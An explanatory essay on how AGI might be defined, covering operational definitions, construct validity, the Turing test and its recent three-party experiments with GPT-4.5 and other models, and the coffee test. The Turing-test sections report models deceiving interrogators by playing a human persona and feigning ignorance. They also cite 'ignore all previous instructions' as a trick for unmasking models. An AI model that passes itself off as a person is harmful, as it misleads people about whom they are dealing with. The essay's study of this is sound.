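# Defining artificial general intelligence: the Turing test, the coffee test and the search for inner properties

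## What a definition of general intelligence has to do

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an artificial system with broad competence, usually compared with a human's. Most people who use the term would accept that much but agree on little else. Some researchers define AGI by observable behavior, such as holding a conversation or making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. Others think it depends on what happens inside the system, though they have trouble saying what that must be. The question has recently become more pressing. When OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released its model Astra on September 3, 2026, it suggested that AGI had arrived or was imminent. Two weeks later Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, observed that AGI had arrived years earlier by some older definitions, and that by others current systems still lack essential faculties.

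### A new name for an old ambition

The earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" is in a paper about arms races, *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997). Gubrud worried about how the balance of power would change once machines could run a war economy. By AGI he meant machines that are at least as complex and fast as the human brain, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can be used wherever an industrial or military operation would otherwise need a human mind. He cared whether they could do jobs such as running a mine, flying an airplane or planning a battle, and did not require them to be conscious or modeled on the brain.

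The term spread only after it was coined a second time. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?* (2011), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel recounted that he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book around 2002 on approaches to broadly capable AI and could not settle on a title. "Real AI" seemed too provocative. Goertzel emailed friends for ideas, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, proposed "artificial general intelligence". Another candidate was "strong AI", which the futurist Ray Kurzweil was already using. But that name implied that other AI was weak, which seemed insulting to the builders of some strong chess programs, and the philosopher John Searle had already used it for a thesis about whether machines have minds. The new name also echoed the "g factor", the common factor that many psychologists infer because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Goertzel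 acknowledged that the name was imperfect, writing that no real system will ever be totally general and that, outside abstract mathematics, nobody has a totally clear idea of what "intelligence" means.

The term "artificial general intelligence" was a contrast with narrow AI, meaning systems built for one kind of task. The standard example of narrow AI is Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes the new term as an attempt to return to the field's original goal of broadly capable, humanlike machines. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, remembers it as a pejorative that separated researchers doing meaningful work from everyone else, although much of the "narrow" work later turned out to help.

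Goertzel told Muehlhauser in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013) that many researchers had privately shared the ambition to build general intelligence but kept quiet to protect their reputations. A workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, brought together about forty people in 2006, and annual conferences followed from 2008. Goertzel kept these meetings neutral about methods to separate the goal from any particular route to it. This probably helped build a community, but it also meant that the field began without a shared theory of what it was trying to build. Wang reports in his introduction *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007, last updated February 2026) that the field still has not converged on one.

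In Wang's account, "general" has at least four meanings. It can mean that a system solves all problems, a definition that critics like to attack but that, according to Wang, no AGI researcher has ever proposed. It can mean that the system solves every problem that humans can solve, or every problem that is computable. Or it can mean that the system can try any problem that one can represent to it, with no guarantee of success.

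### Defining by procedure and defining by inner workings

One way to clarify a murky concept is to give it an operational definition, which defines a thing by the procedure that detects or measures it. The Harvard physicist Percy Bridgman gave the idea its name. In his laboratory he produced pressures nearly a hundred times higher than anyone had reached before, and every existing gauge broke down. He had to invent new ones, which raised the question of what "pressure" meant where no known gauge could measure it.

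Bridgman answered in *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927) that a "concept is synonymous with the corresponding set of operations", a view that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) traces in detail. His main example was length. We measure a goalpost with a ruler and the distance to the moon by timing light's round trip, and Bridgman thought these were, strictly, two concepts. He let physicists use one word for both as long as the two procedures gave the same number wherever both could be applied. He considered this a practical convenience and didn't think the agreement proved that both procedures measured a single underlying quantity.

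Critics replied that nobody could do science this way. The philosopher Carl Hempel objected that concepts of length and temperature would multiply without end, when the aim of science is to connect many measurements through a few concepts. Bridgman later admitted that his slogan went too far when people took it out of context. A milder practice survived, mainly in psychology, in which researchers use an operational definition provisionally and revise it as they learn more. Most proposed tests for AGI seem to belong to this milder kind, but Bridgman's strict view is still useful here. A chatbot without a body may do very well in conversation but cannot attempt to make coffee. If one person defines AGI by conversation and another by household work, they may be using one name for two properties.

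Psychologists had proposed a similar idea before Bridgman's book appeared. In 1923 the psychologist Edwin Boring wrote in *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* that "intelligence is what the tests test". He called this a narrow definition but the only rigorous place to start, to be widened as observation allowed, though people often quote the line as a boast or a joke. He regretted that psychologists had not chosen a more technical word, since the ordinary meaning of "intelligence" is much broader. In 1950 Alan Turing did something similar for machines when he replaced the question "can machines think?" with a game of conversation.

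An internal characterisation defines a thing by the processes, structures or representations inside it, whatever its performance. Chemists define water this way, as H₂O, and the definition holds even for a drop that nobody has tasted or boiled. There is less agreement about what should define intelligence. Wang lists five things that AGI projects try to reproduce: the structure of the brain, human behaviour, the capability to solve hard practical problems, a set of cognitive functions such as learning and reasoning, and some general principle of rationality. Behaviour and capability can be tested directly, while brain structure is internal. Functions and principles could belong to either group, because "learning" may mean something that a system visibly does or a mechanism inside it. Two people can therefore agree that AGI must learn and still disagree about whether a given machine does.

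### Three roles for a test: a thermometer and a warm lamp

Suppose a child who doesn't want to go to school hands over a thermometer that reads 39 °C. One parent concludes that the child has a high temperature. The other has noticed that the bedside lamp is on and the bulb is warm, and suspects that the child used it to heat the thermometer.

If the parents define the child's temperature as whatever this thermometer reads, the lamp is irrelevant. The child's temperature is 39 °C, and the thermometer cannot be wrong. If they treat a high reading, taken properly, as sufficient for a high temperature, they can argue about whether the child took it properly, but a low reading would settle nothing, since the child may just have drunk cold water. And if the reading is only evidence, they have to ask how much more often a feverish child would produce it than a healthy one. The arithmetic is simple:

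odds of fever after the reading = odds before × (chance of this reading with a fever ÷ chance of this reading without one)

Suppose the odds that a child has a fever are one to four before the reading, and that a reading of 39 °C is ordinarily twenty times as likely with a fever as without one. That reading raises the odds to five to one. If a warm lamp makes the same reading nearly as likely in a healthy child, the likelihood ratio falls towards one and the odds hardly change. The parents could agree on all these facts and still disagree about whether the child has a fever, if one used the reading as a definition and the other as evidence.

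Something like this happened with chess. *What is AGI?*, an explainer from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, recalls that Allen Newell and colleagues wrote in 1958 that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". In 1976 the mathematician I. J. Good thought that a program of grandmaster strength would bring us very close to machine "ultra-intelligence". Then narrow programs overtook the best human players, and nobody found general intelligence in them. If AGI had been defined by skill at chess, Deep Blue would count as AGI. Treating chess as evidence instead lets us give it less weight now that we know a system can play superbly without being general. Newell and colleagues had allowed that chess might have a trick to it, as the wheel is a trick for getting about without legs.

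AI researchers often accuse sceptics of moving the goalposts after each success. The charge seems fair if a sceptic said in advance that passing a test was sufficient for general intelligence and withdrew the test once a machine passed, but unfair if they offered it only as evidence. People who propose a test rarely say which of these they mean.

The history of temperature gives some support to testing first and theorising later. *Measurement and Measurement Theory*, an encyclopedia article, notes that Galileo had a working instrument in 1592 and that Daniel Fahrenheit made his mercury thermometer about a century later, long before physicists established the conservation of energy. But in the winter of 1759–60 Joseph Adam Braun of St. Petersburg saw mercury freeze, and a mercury column can't measure temperatures below that point. If temperature had simply been the height of the mercury, it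 would have made no sense to ask how much colder things could get. Investigators carried on with other instruments because they thought they were measuring something that mercury had only tracked. Without such an idea, agreement between instruments is weak evidence. *Operationism again*, a comment on Bridgman's legacy, points out that a thermometer in the mouth and a tape measure around the belly may both read 37, but we can infer nothing from the match.

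It is an open question whether intelligence will turn out to be measurable in the way temperature is. In *The Mystery Of The "A" Men* (1922), the journalist Walter Lippmann doubted the comparison with physical measurement. He argued that people have learned to isolate length and weight, whether in an army of soldiers or a heap of bricks, but he did not think that intelligence testers had isolated anything in that way.

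### Construct validity, and the capacity behind a performance

In *The Reliability of Intelligence Tests*, Lippmann also asked his readers to imagine a committee ordered to measure the true athletic capacity of all men, for the whole of their careers, using tests that take no more than an hour. He thought this task was no larger than what intelligence testers claimed to do. The committee could certainly produce scores, but the scores might not measure athletic capacity. Psychologists now call this a question of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the property its users say it measures.

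The question only makes sense if the test does not define the property. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a procedure that exhausts the meaning of a concept is automatically valid, by convention. Boring, for example, did not fault the wartime intelligence tests when some competent army surgeons scored low on them. He said the surgeons had the knowledge and skill that the army needed, but that these were special abilities, which the men had probably acquired relatively late. Under his definition, a surgeon's low score could not be evidence against the tests, however brilliant the surgeon was.

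Once the concept means more than the test, researchers can check the test's validity by asking whether scores fit what else the concept predicts. They have done this for people for a century, but very little of that work carries over to machines. A person who passes the bar exam has usually learned much that the exam does not cover, so the score is a decent guide to the rest. A language model's training text, however, might have included similar questions. Mitchell argues in Scientific American that common benchmarks do not distinguish a system that repeats its training data from one with flexible ability, and that a machine with a human's score may not be able to do what that human could. The computer scientist Amelia Hardy says in Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* that it is hard to know that the tests measure what we care about.

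The underlying difference is between a performance, which is something a system did on one occasion, and a capacity, which is what it could do across a range of occasions, most of which never happen. A performance can overstate or understate a capacity. *Intelligence and Efficiency Tests Distinguished*, an early text on school testing, notes that two pupils of very different ability may get the same score in addition because one of them has had more practice. A capable person may also do badly because of nerves or a time limit. Boring compared intelligence to power in physics, the amount of work done in a given time, and special abilities to the machines that put it to use. Power can be observed only through some machine.

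AGI is nearly always a claim about capacity. Pei Wang and Goertzel wrote in 2007 that they meant a system with "the potential to solve any problem in any domain, given proper experience". No finite set of performances can prove that a system has this potential. In a thought experiment from MIRI, engineers combine the best narrow programs into one "Kludge AI", superhuman at a few tasks and poor at most. Individual humans have a rather similar profile. Extra hardware might improve the Kludge AI on many tasks at once, producing correlations between its scores like those behind the g factor in people. But it could not carry learning from one domain into another or cope with a problem that nobody had prepared it for. A test made only of the tasks its builders had in mind would not detect either weakness.

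### Why one definition does not suit everyone

People disagree partly because they want the definition for different purposes. Scientists want one that picks out something real and helps to explain it, and they can tolerate vagueness for decades while they develop the theory. Engineers need milestones they can check soon. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a graded scale that they deliberately based on what a system can do, not how it does it. One of them, Meredith Ringel Morris, told Scientific American that people liked having a "practical, empirical definition".

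Forecasters need an event that people with opposite expectations would agree had happened. MIRI's explainer leaned towards testing whether machines could do economically important jobs, though its author expected to replace this test as AGI drew nearer. Parties to a contract need wording that a court could apply, even if it is crude, because money may depend on it, as it has between OpenAI and Microsoft.

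Wang told Scientific American that no regulation could fit all the definitions of AGI in use. Some of them differ widely. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from the US Marine Corps University, equates AGI with an intellect that greatly exceeds human abilities in all relevant domains. A rule based on that definition would not cover a system with human breadth and skill. In Musser's article, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google treats generality and level of ability as separate dimensions: a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate.

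People disagree about what would show that a machine has general intelligence. Those who follow Turing hold that a machine that can pass for a person in open conversation has shown intelligence, or come close to showing it. Defenders of the coffee test reply that talk is too easy and that a machine must show competence in physical work, in a home that nobody has prepared. Others would count a machine as general once it earned a degree, did a job or made a profit. Researchers who distrust any single task list many abilities and ask for adequate scores on all or most of them. Those who take a more mathematical approach measure a system's success across a vast range of possible environments, or how efficiently it learns new skills. Critics of all these proposals argue that two systems could behave alike and only one of them be intelligent, because intelligence depends on how a system produces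 its behaviour. Some theorists claim to prove that AGI is impossible or infeasible, and their critics answer that a phrase like "most abilities" has too many precise readings for one proof to rule them all out. Some competent judges think that the systems of 2026 already qualify, while others, looking at much the same machines, disagree.

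## The Turing test: judging by conversation

### A party game in place of a question

In 1950 Alan Turing, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, described a party game for three people. A man and a woman sit out of sight of an interrogator, who knows them only as X and Y and asks questions to work out which is the man. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help. Both type their answers so that their voices don't reveal who they are. If the interrogator asks about hair, the man can describe a woman's haircut, and when the woman insists that she is the real woman, he can type the same thing.

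Turing then replaced the man with a machine and asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often as before. He proposed this question as a substitute for "can machines think?", which he did not believe anyone could settle by defining its words. The definitions would have to follow ordinary usage, so the answer would come from something like an opinion poll, which he thought absurd. He limited "machines" to digital computers, and asked whether some imaginable computer would do well at the game, not whether any computer of 1950 would.

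In what is now called the Turing test, a judge converses by text with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. Some commentators believe Turing wanted the machine to impersonate a woman. The philosopher Jack Copeland, in his introduction to a reprint of Turing's paper, finds this unlikely, since Turing later gives the woman's place to a man and speaks elsewhere of a machine pretending to be a man. Copeland thinks the party game provides a baseline for scoring the machine. If men who play it fool the interrogator in 40% of games, a machine that also manages 40% has matched them. Later experimenters have mostly skipped the human game and compared the machine's success rate with the 50% expected from chance, which is a stricter standard if men usually fail.

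Turing also predicted that in about fifty years, a computer with storage for a billion binary digits (about 125 megabytes) would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying it after five minutes of questions. The machine then running at Manchester could store about 165,000 digits.

### Why Turing offered no definition

Turing said that he did not want to define thinking, though many writers describe his test as an operational definition of thinking or intelligence. He made the remark in *Can automatic calculating machines be said to think?* (1952), a BBC radio discussion with the mathematician Max Newman, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and the philosopher Richard Braithwaite. According to IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, he added that he saw no need for the speakers to agree on a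 definition, and several listeners complained to the BBC that they had not heard one.

The 1950 paper supports the same conclusion. Turing imagined a man trying to pass for a machine and failing at once because he was slow and inaccurate at arithmetic. A machine might likewise lose the game because what it did, though it deserved to be called thinking, was very different from what a person does. Turing considered this a very strong objection, and replied only that it need not worry anyone if a machine did manage to play well. Copeland concludes that success in the game is arguably sufficient for thinking but not necessary. Turing's position is therefore close to that of the parent who accepts a high thermometer reading as enough to show a fever but learns nothing from a low one.

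It is still a bold claim, and Copeland reads it as being about machines that somebody could really build. On his reading, the lookup-table machine, which would converse by retrieving replies from an impossibly large store, refutes a definition that Turing never gave. Turing also did not claim that the game would explain consciousness. He thought people could answer his question without solving that mystery.

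On the radio he also predicted that it would be at least a hundred years before a machine stood any chance with no questions barred. This is compatible with his forecast for the end of the century, which concerned an average interrogator, five minutes of questions and a machine that would still lose most of its games.

### The case for conversation

The main argument for the test is that the judge can ask about anything and follow up on the answers. An exam covers only what its writer thought of, and a builder who knows the questions can prepare a machine for them. Turing thought that questions and answers could cover almost any field of human endeavour, and his examples include a request for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, a sum and a chess problem. The imagined witness declines to write the sonnet. It pauses for thirty seconds before adding 34,957 and 70,764 to get 105,621, which is 100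 too low. Turing does not comment on the error, but he says later in the paper that a well-programmed machine would make mistakes on purpose.

The follow-up questions may matter even more than the range of subjects. Turing compared the game to an oral examination, which teachers use to find out whether a pupil understands something or has learnt it parrot fashion. In his example, the examiner asks whether Shakespeare could have compared someone to a spring day instead of a summer's day, and the witness replies that it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests a winter's day, which would scan, but the witness says nobody wants to be compared to one. The examiner then says that Christmas is a winter's day, and that Mr Pickwick would probably not mind the comparison. To answer questions like these, a witness has to know about metre, compliments, Dickens and what people usually mean by a winter's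 day, and has to combine this knowledge in a way that nobody prepared for. A system that could do this on any subject a judge chose would have much of what people mean by general competence.

Text also removes differences that seem irrelevant to intelligence. Turing wanted a fairly sharp line between physical and intellectual capacities, and he saw no reason to penalise a machine for doing badly in beauty competitions or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. In the radio discussion he said that we are not interested in a brain having the consistency of cold porridge. According to IEEE Spectrum, his main message was about fairness. We decide that other people think by dealing with them, without examining their brains, and he thought we should judge computers the same way. People who think that intelligence requires a body disagree that physical capacities are irrelevant, and a later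 proposal, the Total Turing Test, tests physical behaviour as well.

### ELIZA, the Loebner Prize and Eugene Goostman

All this assumes that judges will use their freedom well, and past attempts at the test give reason to doubt that they will. In 1966 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum published ELIZA, a program that picked out keywords in what a person typed and turned them back into questions, as a psychotherapist might. Weizenbaum had chosen a role that requires almost no knowledge of the world, yet some people believed they were talking to a person. Kenneth Colby's PARRY of 1972 imitated a patient with paranoid schizophrenia, and psychiatrists who compared its transcripts with those of real patients told them apart about as well as they would have by guessing.

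From 1991 until 2019, programs competed regularly in a version of Turing's game for the Loebner Prize, named after its sponsor Hugh Loebner. Until 1995, the rules limited each conversation to a single topic, which removed most of the game's difficulty. The first winner did well partly because it imitated human typing errors. Each contest awarded a bronze medal to the most humanlike entry, but no program ever won the silver medal, which was for text-only conversation, or the gold, which also required sound and pictures.

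In 2014, a chatbot called Eugene Goostman, which posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, convinced 33% of the judges that it was human in five-minute conversations at an event organised by the University of Reading. Its programmers had chosen a character whose age and shaky English would excuse his mistakes. The organisers announced that a machine had passed the Turing test, using Turing's forecast as the pass mark. Turing had predicted that interrogators would be wrong 30% of the time by about 2000, but he never said that fooling 30% of them would show that a machine could think. IEEE Spectrum denies that Goostman passed, although the pretence itself was within the rules, since Turing allowed the machine "all sorts of tricks".

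### The three-party experiments

Large language models did much better. Jones and Bergen (2023), in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, ran a public online game in which each judge talked to one witness and then said whether it was a human or a machine. Judges called OpenAI's GPT-4 human in 49.7% of games when it had its best instructions, compared with 22% for ELIZA and 66% for real people. Jones and Bergen (2024) ran a controlled version with five-minute conversations, reported in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*. Judges called GPT-4 human 54% of the time and real people 67% of the time.

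A judge who questions one witness at a time can call every witness human, so a machine can convince half the judges and still seem less human than people do. In Turing's original test, the judge questions a human and a machine together and must decide which is human. Judges detected older language models more than 90% of the time under these rules. Jones and Bergen (2026) tested newer models in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. They first circulated the results in 2025, and the published version adds a longer experiment.

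The researchers recruited 126 psychology undergraduates in San Diego and 158 people through Prolific, a website that finds paid participants for research. Each participant played eight games, four as the interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator chatted with a person and a machine in side-by-side windows for up to five minutes, exchanging messages of up to 300 characters. The interrogator then had to decide which of the two was human. After exclusions, 1,023 games remained, with a median length of eight messages and 4.2 minutes.

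The machines were GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o from OpenAI, LLaMa-3.1-405B from Meta, and a version of ELIZA. The language models got one of two sets of instructions. The minimal set told the model that it was in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human, and added some recent news and details of the game. The persona set also told the model to play a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The researchers chose this character after trying five sets of instructions on seven models. They later ran a fifteen-minute version with 205 new Prolific participants and 396 games. By then OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5, so they used GPT-5 instead.

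The table gives each system's win rate, which is the percentage of games in which the interrogator picked the machine as the human.

| System and instructions | Students, 5 min | Prolific, 5 min | Both groups, 5 min | Prolific, 15 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | 73% | – |
| GPT-5, persona | – | – | – | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, minimal | 26% | 47% | 38% | – |
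| GPT-4.5, minimal | 28% | 42% | 36% | – |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o, minimal | 17% | 25% | 21% | – |

With the persona, interrogators could not reliably tell any of the language models in these experiments from the person. With minimal instructions, LLaMa and GPT-4.5 did about as well as chance among the Prolific participants but clearly worse among the students, who shared a campus and its slang with the human witnesses. Giving interrogators three times as long did not make them reliable at picking out the person. The newest model tested, GPT-5, dates from August 2025.

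### What a win rate of 73% means

Interrogators had to choose which of two witnesses was human, so the machine's and the person's win rates add up to 100%. They chose GPT-4.5 with the persona in 185 of 254 games (73%) and the real person in the other 69 (27%). The machine would score 0% if interrogators could always tell the two apart, and about 50% if they could only guess. The 73% cannot be compared directly with the 54% that GPT-4 achieved in the earlier experiment, where a judge could call both a machine and a person human in separate conversations.

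A perfect imitation of the average participant should therefore score about 50%. GPT-4.5 scored 73% because the interrogators were responding to some difference between it and the people it played against, but drew the wrong conclusion from it. An observer who knew this and reversed every verdict would have identified GPT-4.5 correctly in 73% of its games, close to the 77% accuracy the interrogators achieved with ELIZA.

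Jones and Bergen attribute the result to interrogators' expectations. Interrogators cannot observe humanness, so they can only compare each witness with their idea of how people and AI systems write. The persona fitted those ideas well. The human witnesses had no coaching, and Jones and Bergen suggest that they might have done equally well if they too had been told to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang. They also point out that people differ. If a lively writer and a terse one competed as witnesses, interrogators who had to call one of them a machine might usually choose the terse one, but nobody would conclude that the lively writer was more human. This seems a fair reply to the objection that a score above 50% is really a failure. It also means that such a score gives no reason to call GPT-4.5 "more human" than people. The word "seem" in the title of UC San Diego's announcement,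 *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, is therefore accurate.

Results near 50% have a different problem. They mean that the experiment detected no difference between the machine and a person, but an experiment can miss a real difference because it is too small. Among the students, LLaMa with the persona won 49 of 108 games. By a simple calculation, that is consistent with a true rate of about 36% to 55%, so the machine may have been as convincing as a person or noticeably worse. The computer scientists Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford complained in *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995) that Turing's game requires experimenters to prove a null result. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA partly to answer this. Interrogators usually identified ELIZA as a machine, which shows that they were paying at least some attention.

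### Too easy: credulous judges

Critics have long said that the test is too easy because people readily see a mind in simple programs. ELIZA's 23% is not clear evidence for this. Jones and Bergen read the conversations and found that many interrogators had picked ELIZA as the human because it did not behave like the AI systems they knew. Some thought it too sarcastic or too rude to be an AI. These interrogators were relying on an outdated idea of how machines behave.

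That defends the judges more than the test. With minimal instructions, GPT-4o scored about the same as ELIZA, a program that matches keywords, yet almost nobody would say they are equally intelligent. GPT-4.5 doubled its score when it was given a character to play, although it knew no more and reasoned no better. Neither should have happened if the score measured intelligence. Jones and Bergen reply that any AI system needs some instructions, and that a model without them would fail simply because it would admit to being an AI. They also argue that superficial tricks cannot explain a pass, because the machine has to seem more human than half of the real people it is compared with. They are probably right that slang alone would not get ELIZA to 50%, but a model could still pass mainly because of its style if the interrogators test for little else.

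Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in 50%. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. When they explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned the witness's language (27%) or the flow of the conversation (23%), and some reported only a gut feeling. The experiment comes close to the conditions of Turing's forecast, with ordinary interrogators and five minutes of questioning, and the machines did far better than he predicted. It is much weaker evidence about his argument that an interrogator can probe any subject, because few of these interrogators tried to do so.

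More skilled judges might spot the machine more often. Interrogators were most accurate when they typed something strange, such as random letters, or told the witness to ignore all previous instructions, a common trick for disrupting language models. Questions about the weather or human experiences, which are well covered in the models' training data, were among the least useful. In the three-party experiments, neither knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots reliably helped. In their 2023 study, however, Jones and Bergen found that people who knew more about the models, or had played more games, were better at spotting them. Jones and Bergen have not yet tried recruiting experts, paying for correct answers or running games of an hour or more.

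### Too hard: human quirks

The opposite complaint is that the test demands things that have nothing to do with intelligence. The cognitive scientist Robert French illustrated it with a fable in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990). The people of a Nordic island want to define flight, but the only flying animals they have ever seen are seagulls. They agree that a machine flies if nobody watching it on radar can tell it from a seagull. Anything that passed this test could fly, but aeroplanes, helicopters and bats would all fail because they don't fly like seagulls.

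French thought that an interrogator could do the same to a thinking machine by asking what he called subcognitive questions, which draw on associations that people pick up without noticing. For example, the interrogator could ask the witnesses to rate "Flugblogs", on a scale from 0 to 10, as a name for a breakfast cereal, or for air-filled bags that people wear on their feet to walk on water. Most English speakers have a feeling about this but can't say where they got it. The interrogator would collect answers from many people beforehand and then see which witness's answers fitted them. Another version uses reaction times, since people recognise "butter" faster if they have just seen "bread". French argued that no machine, however intelligent, could get through such questions unless it had experienced the world as people do.

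Defenders of Turing can accept most of this. If passing is sufficient but not necessary, a machine that fails because of Flugblogs may still be intelligent. Turing said nearly as much when he imagined a man failing to pass for a machine. French's claim about experience is harder to defend now. In 2001 the computer scientist Peter Turney showed that a program could answer rating questions of this kind using statistics about which words occur together on web pages, and language models learn from far more text than Turney used. Reaction times would have to be handled separately, and Jones and Bergen delayed each machine's messages according to their length.

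Hayes and Ford worried that the test would make researchers spend effort on giving machines human weaknesses, since a machine succeeds only if it is indistinguishable from a person. Turing had foreseen part of this when he said that his machine would get sums wrong on purpose. In later tests, interrogators' verdicts were among the most reliable when they were based on the witness not knowing something, and Jones and Bergen conclude that a modern language model has to feign ignorance to win. A machine with broad competence would have to hide much of it to pass, so a low score is poor evidence against AGI.

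### Aimed at deception

A machine in Turing's game also has to lie, while the human witness only has to be honest. In Neuroscience News' *Advanced AI Passes the Turing Test for the First Time*, Jones calls it "a game about lying for the models" and says they seem to be very good at it. One reply is that lying well takes intelligence, because the liar has to track what the other person believes and expects. Another is that experimenters could make the task equal by having both witnesses pretend. Some scholars read Turing's paper as describing such a game, in which the man and the machine both claim to be a woman.

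Neither reply helps much with systems trained to say truthfully that they are AI. Such a system loses as soon as the interrogator asks, and interrogators did ask directly in 19% of games. The loss reflects the system's training or instructions and is almost no evidence about its abilities. But because passing requires deception, the test does help identify systems that can probably impersonate people in short exchanges with strangers. Jones and Bergen treat this ability as an immediate social danger, whether or not the system is intelligent.

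### Stricter versions

In 2003 the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of programs that encode expert knowledge, proposed repairing the test by replacing the interrogator with an expert. In his game, a machine competes with a leading scientist, engineer or doctor, and a judge from the same field sets problems and asks for explanations and theories. The machine passes if the judge cannot identify the human more often than by chance. Small talk does not help the machine, and an expert judge is harder to impress. Because a machine could pass in one field and be useless outside it, Feigenbaum wanted the game played in three. Three fields are still a small sample of what people can do, and a machine plainly better than the human expert would fail because the judge could tell them apart.

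The futurist Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor kept the conversation general but made it much longer. In 2002, Kurzweil bet Kapor $20,000 that a machine would pass a Turing test by the end of 2029. Kapor argued that people learn what they know partly through having bodies and living among others, and that a machine could not learn this from text. Under their rules, three judges each interview one machine and three people, spending two hours with each. The machine has to convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank all four candidates by how human they seem, and the machine's median rank has to equal or beat that of at least two of the people. The second condition is a sensible addition because it tests whether the machine falls within the range of human variation. Jones and Bergen's results don't settle the bet, because their longest conversations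 lasted fifteen minutes, which the interrogator split between two witnesses.

In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng (2026) proposes a "Turing-AGI Test" in which the machine doesn't have to imitate a person. The candidate, either a machine or a skilled professional, uses a computer with internet access and ordinary software, including Zoom. A judge designs several days of work, such as training as a call centre operator and then taking calls while receiving feedback. The machine passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human, and being faster or more accurate doesn't count against it.

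Ng keeps what he considers the most valuable part of Turing's game, the judge's freedom. Developers tune their models, at least indirectly, to published tests, but they cannot tune them to a task that a judge has not yet invented. He proposed the test because he thought companies were claiming to be close to AGI by setting too low a standard, and he would welcome a contest that every system failed, since it would reduce the hype. He defines AGI as AI that can do any intellectual task that a human can. Doing one job falls far short of that, and a system built for call centres might pass if the judge chose call-centre work. How much a pass shows therefore depends on how many judges take part and how varied their tasks are, which Ng leaves open. His candidate also works entirely through a screen, like a remote employee without a webcam, so it could pass without being able to find the kettle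 in a stranger's kitchen.

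## The coffee test: judging by physical work in an unfamiliar place

### From Wozniak's doubt to Hall's protocol

In July 2007, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak predicted in PC World that no robot would ever make coffee in a house it did not know. MIRI gives this remark as the inspiration for the coffee test, in which a robot enters an unfamiliar home and makes coffee there. Wozniak himself set no rules and did not offer the task as a definition of intelligence.

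The rules came from J. Storrs Hall, a computer scientist. According to his *Curriculum Vitae*, he was president in 2009 and 2010 of the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes nanotechnology and other future technologies. Ben Goertzel and Itamar Arel had organised a workshop at the University of Tennessee to plan a roadmap to AGI, and the participants wanted tasks that a general intelligence could do but no hand-coded narrow program could. The Turing test was the classic example, but they thought it set the bar too high and required a machine to fool a judge as well as show basic intelligence. Hall proposed a test he called the Wozniak Test, and published it within days in the Foresight Institute's *AGI Roadmap meeting*. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012), which Hall wrote with eleven others, dates the workshop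 to October 2009 and reprints the rules almost unchanged.

The two texts describe the task differently, which affects what a pass would show. Hall first called it a *pons asinorum* (Latin for "bridge of asses") for embodied AGI, meaning AGI that has a body to act with. The phrase is an old nickname for an early theorem in Euclid that weak pupils could not get past. A pupil who got past it was ready to continue with geometry but had hardly mastered the subject. The 2012 article calls the task a "Turing test equivalent for embodied AGI", which sounds much more like a sufficient condition.

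Goertzel and colleagues published a shorter version in 2012. As MIRI quotes it, the robot has to go into an average American house and work out how to make coffee, which includes identifying the machine, learning what its buttons do and finding the coffee in the cabinet. This version leaves out the front door, the householder, the request for a particular kind of coffee and the ban on physical help. It is now the version most people know, and many credit it to Wozniak. A question on the prediction market Manifold, *Will a robot be created that is capable of passing Steve Wozniak's "Coffee Test"*, says that he proposed it as a benchmark. He did eventually set a similar test when, as Assembly Magazine reports, he challenged inventors to create a robot that could walk into his own house in Silicon Valley and brew a perfect cup.

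### From the front door to the cup

In Hall's full protocol, the robot starts at the door of a typical house or flat. The householder has agreed to the test but has no other connection with the team and no special knowledge of AI or robotics. The robot has to ring a bell, use a knocker or knock on the door. To use a bell or knocker, it needs vision to find a small object that varies widely in appearance, and enough arm control to press or strike it.

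When the householder answers, the robot must explain itself and may enter only once invited. It needs to recognise, understand and produce speech. It also needs some social sense, because people rarely phrase invitations in a standard way. For example, it has to tell an invitation such as "Oh, you'd better come in" from a request to wait such as "Hang on a minute".

Next, the robot has to find the kitchen without a map, navigating by sight and using what it knows about how people arrange their homes. It then has to find the supplies and equipment, which may mean opening cupboards and recognising coffee in whatever container the household uses. If the householder points and says that the coffee is "in that cabinet over there", the robot has to interpret the gesture as well as the sentence.

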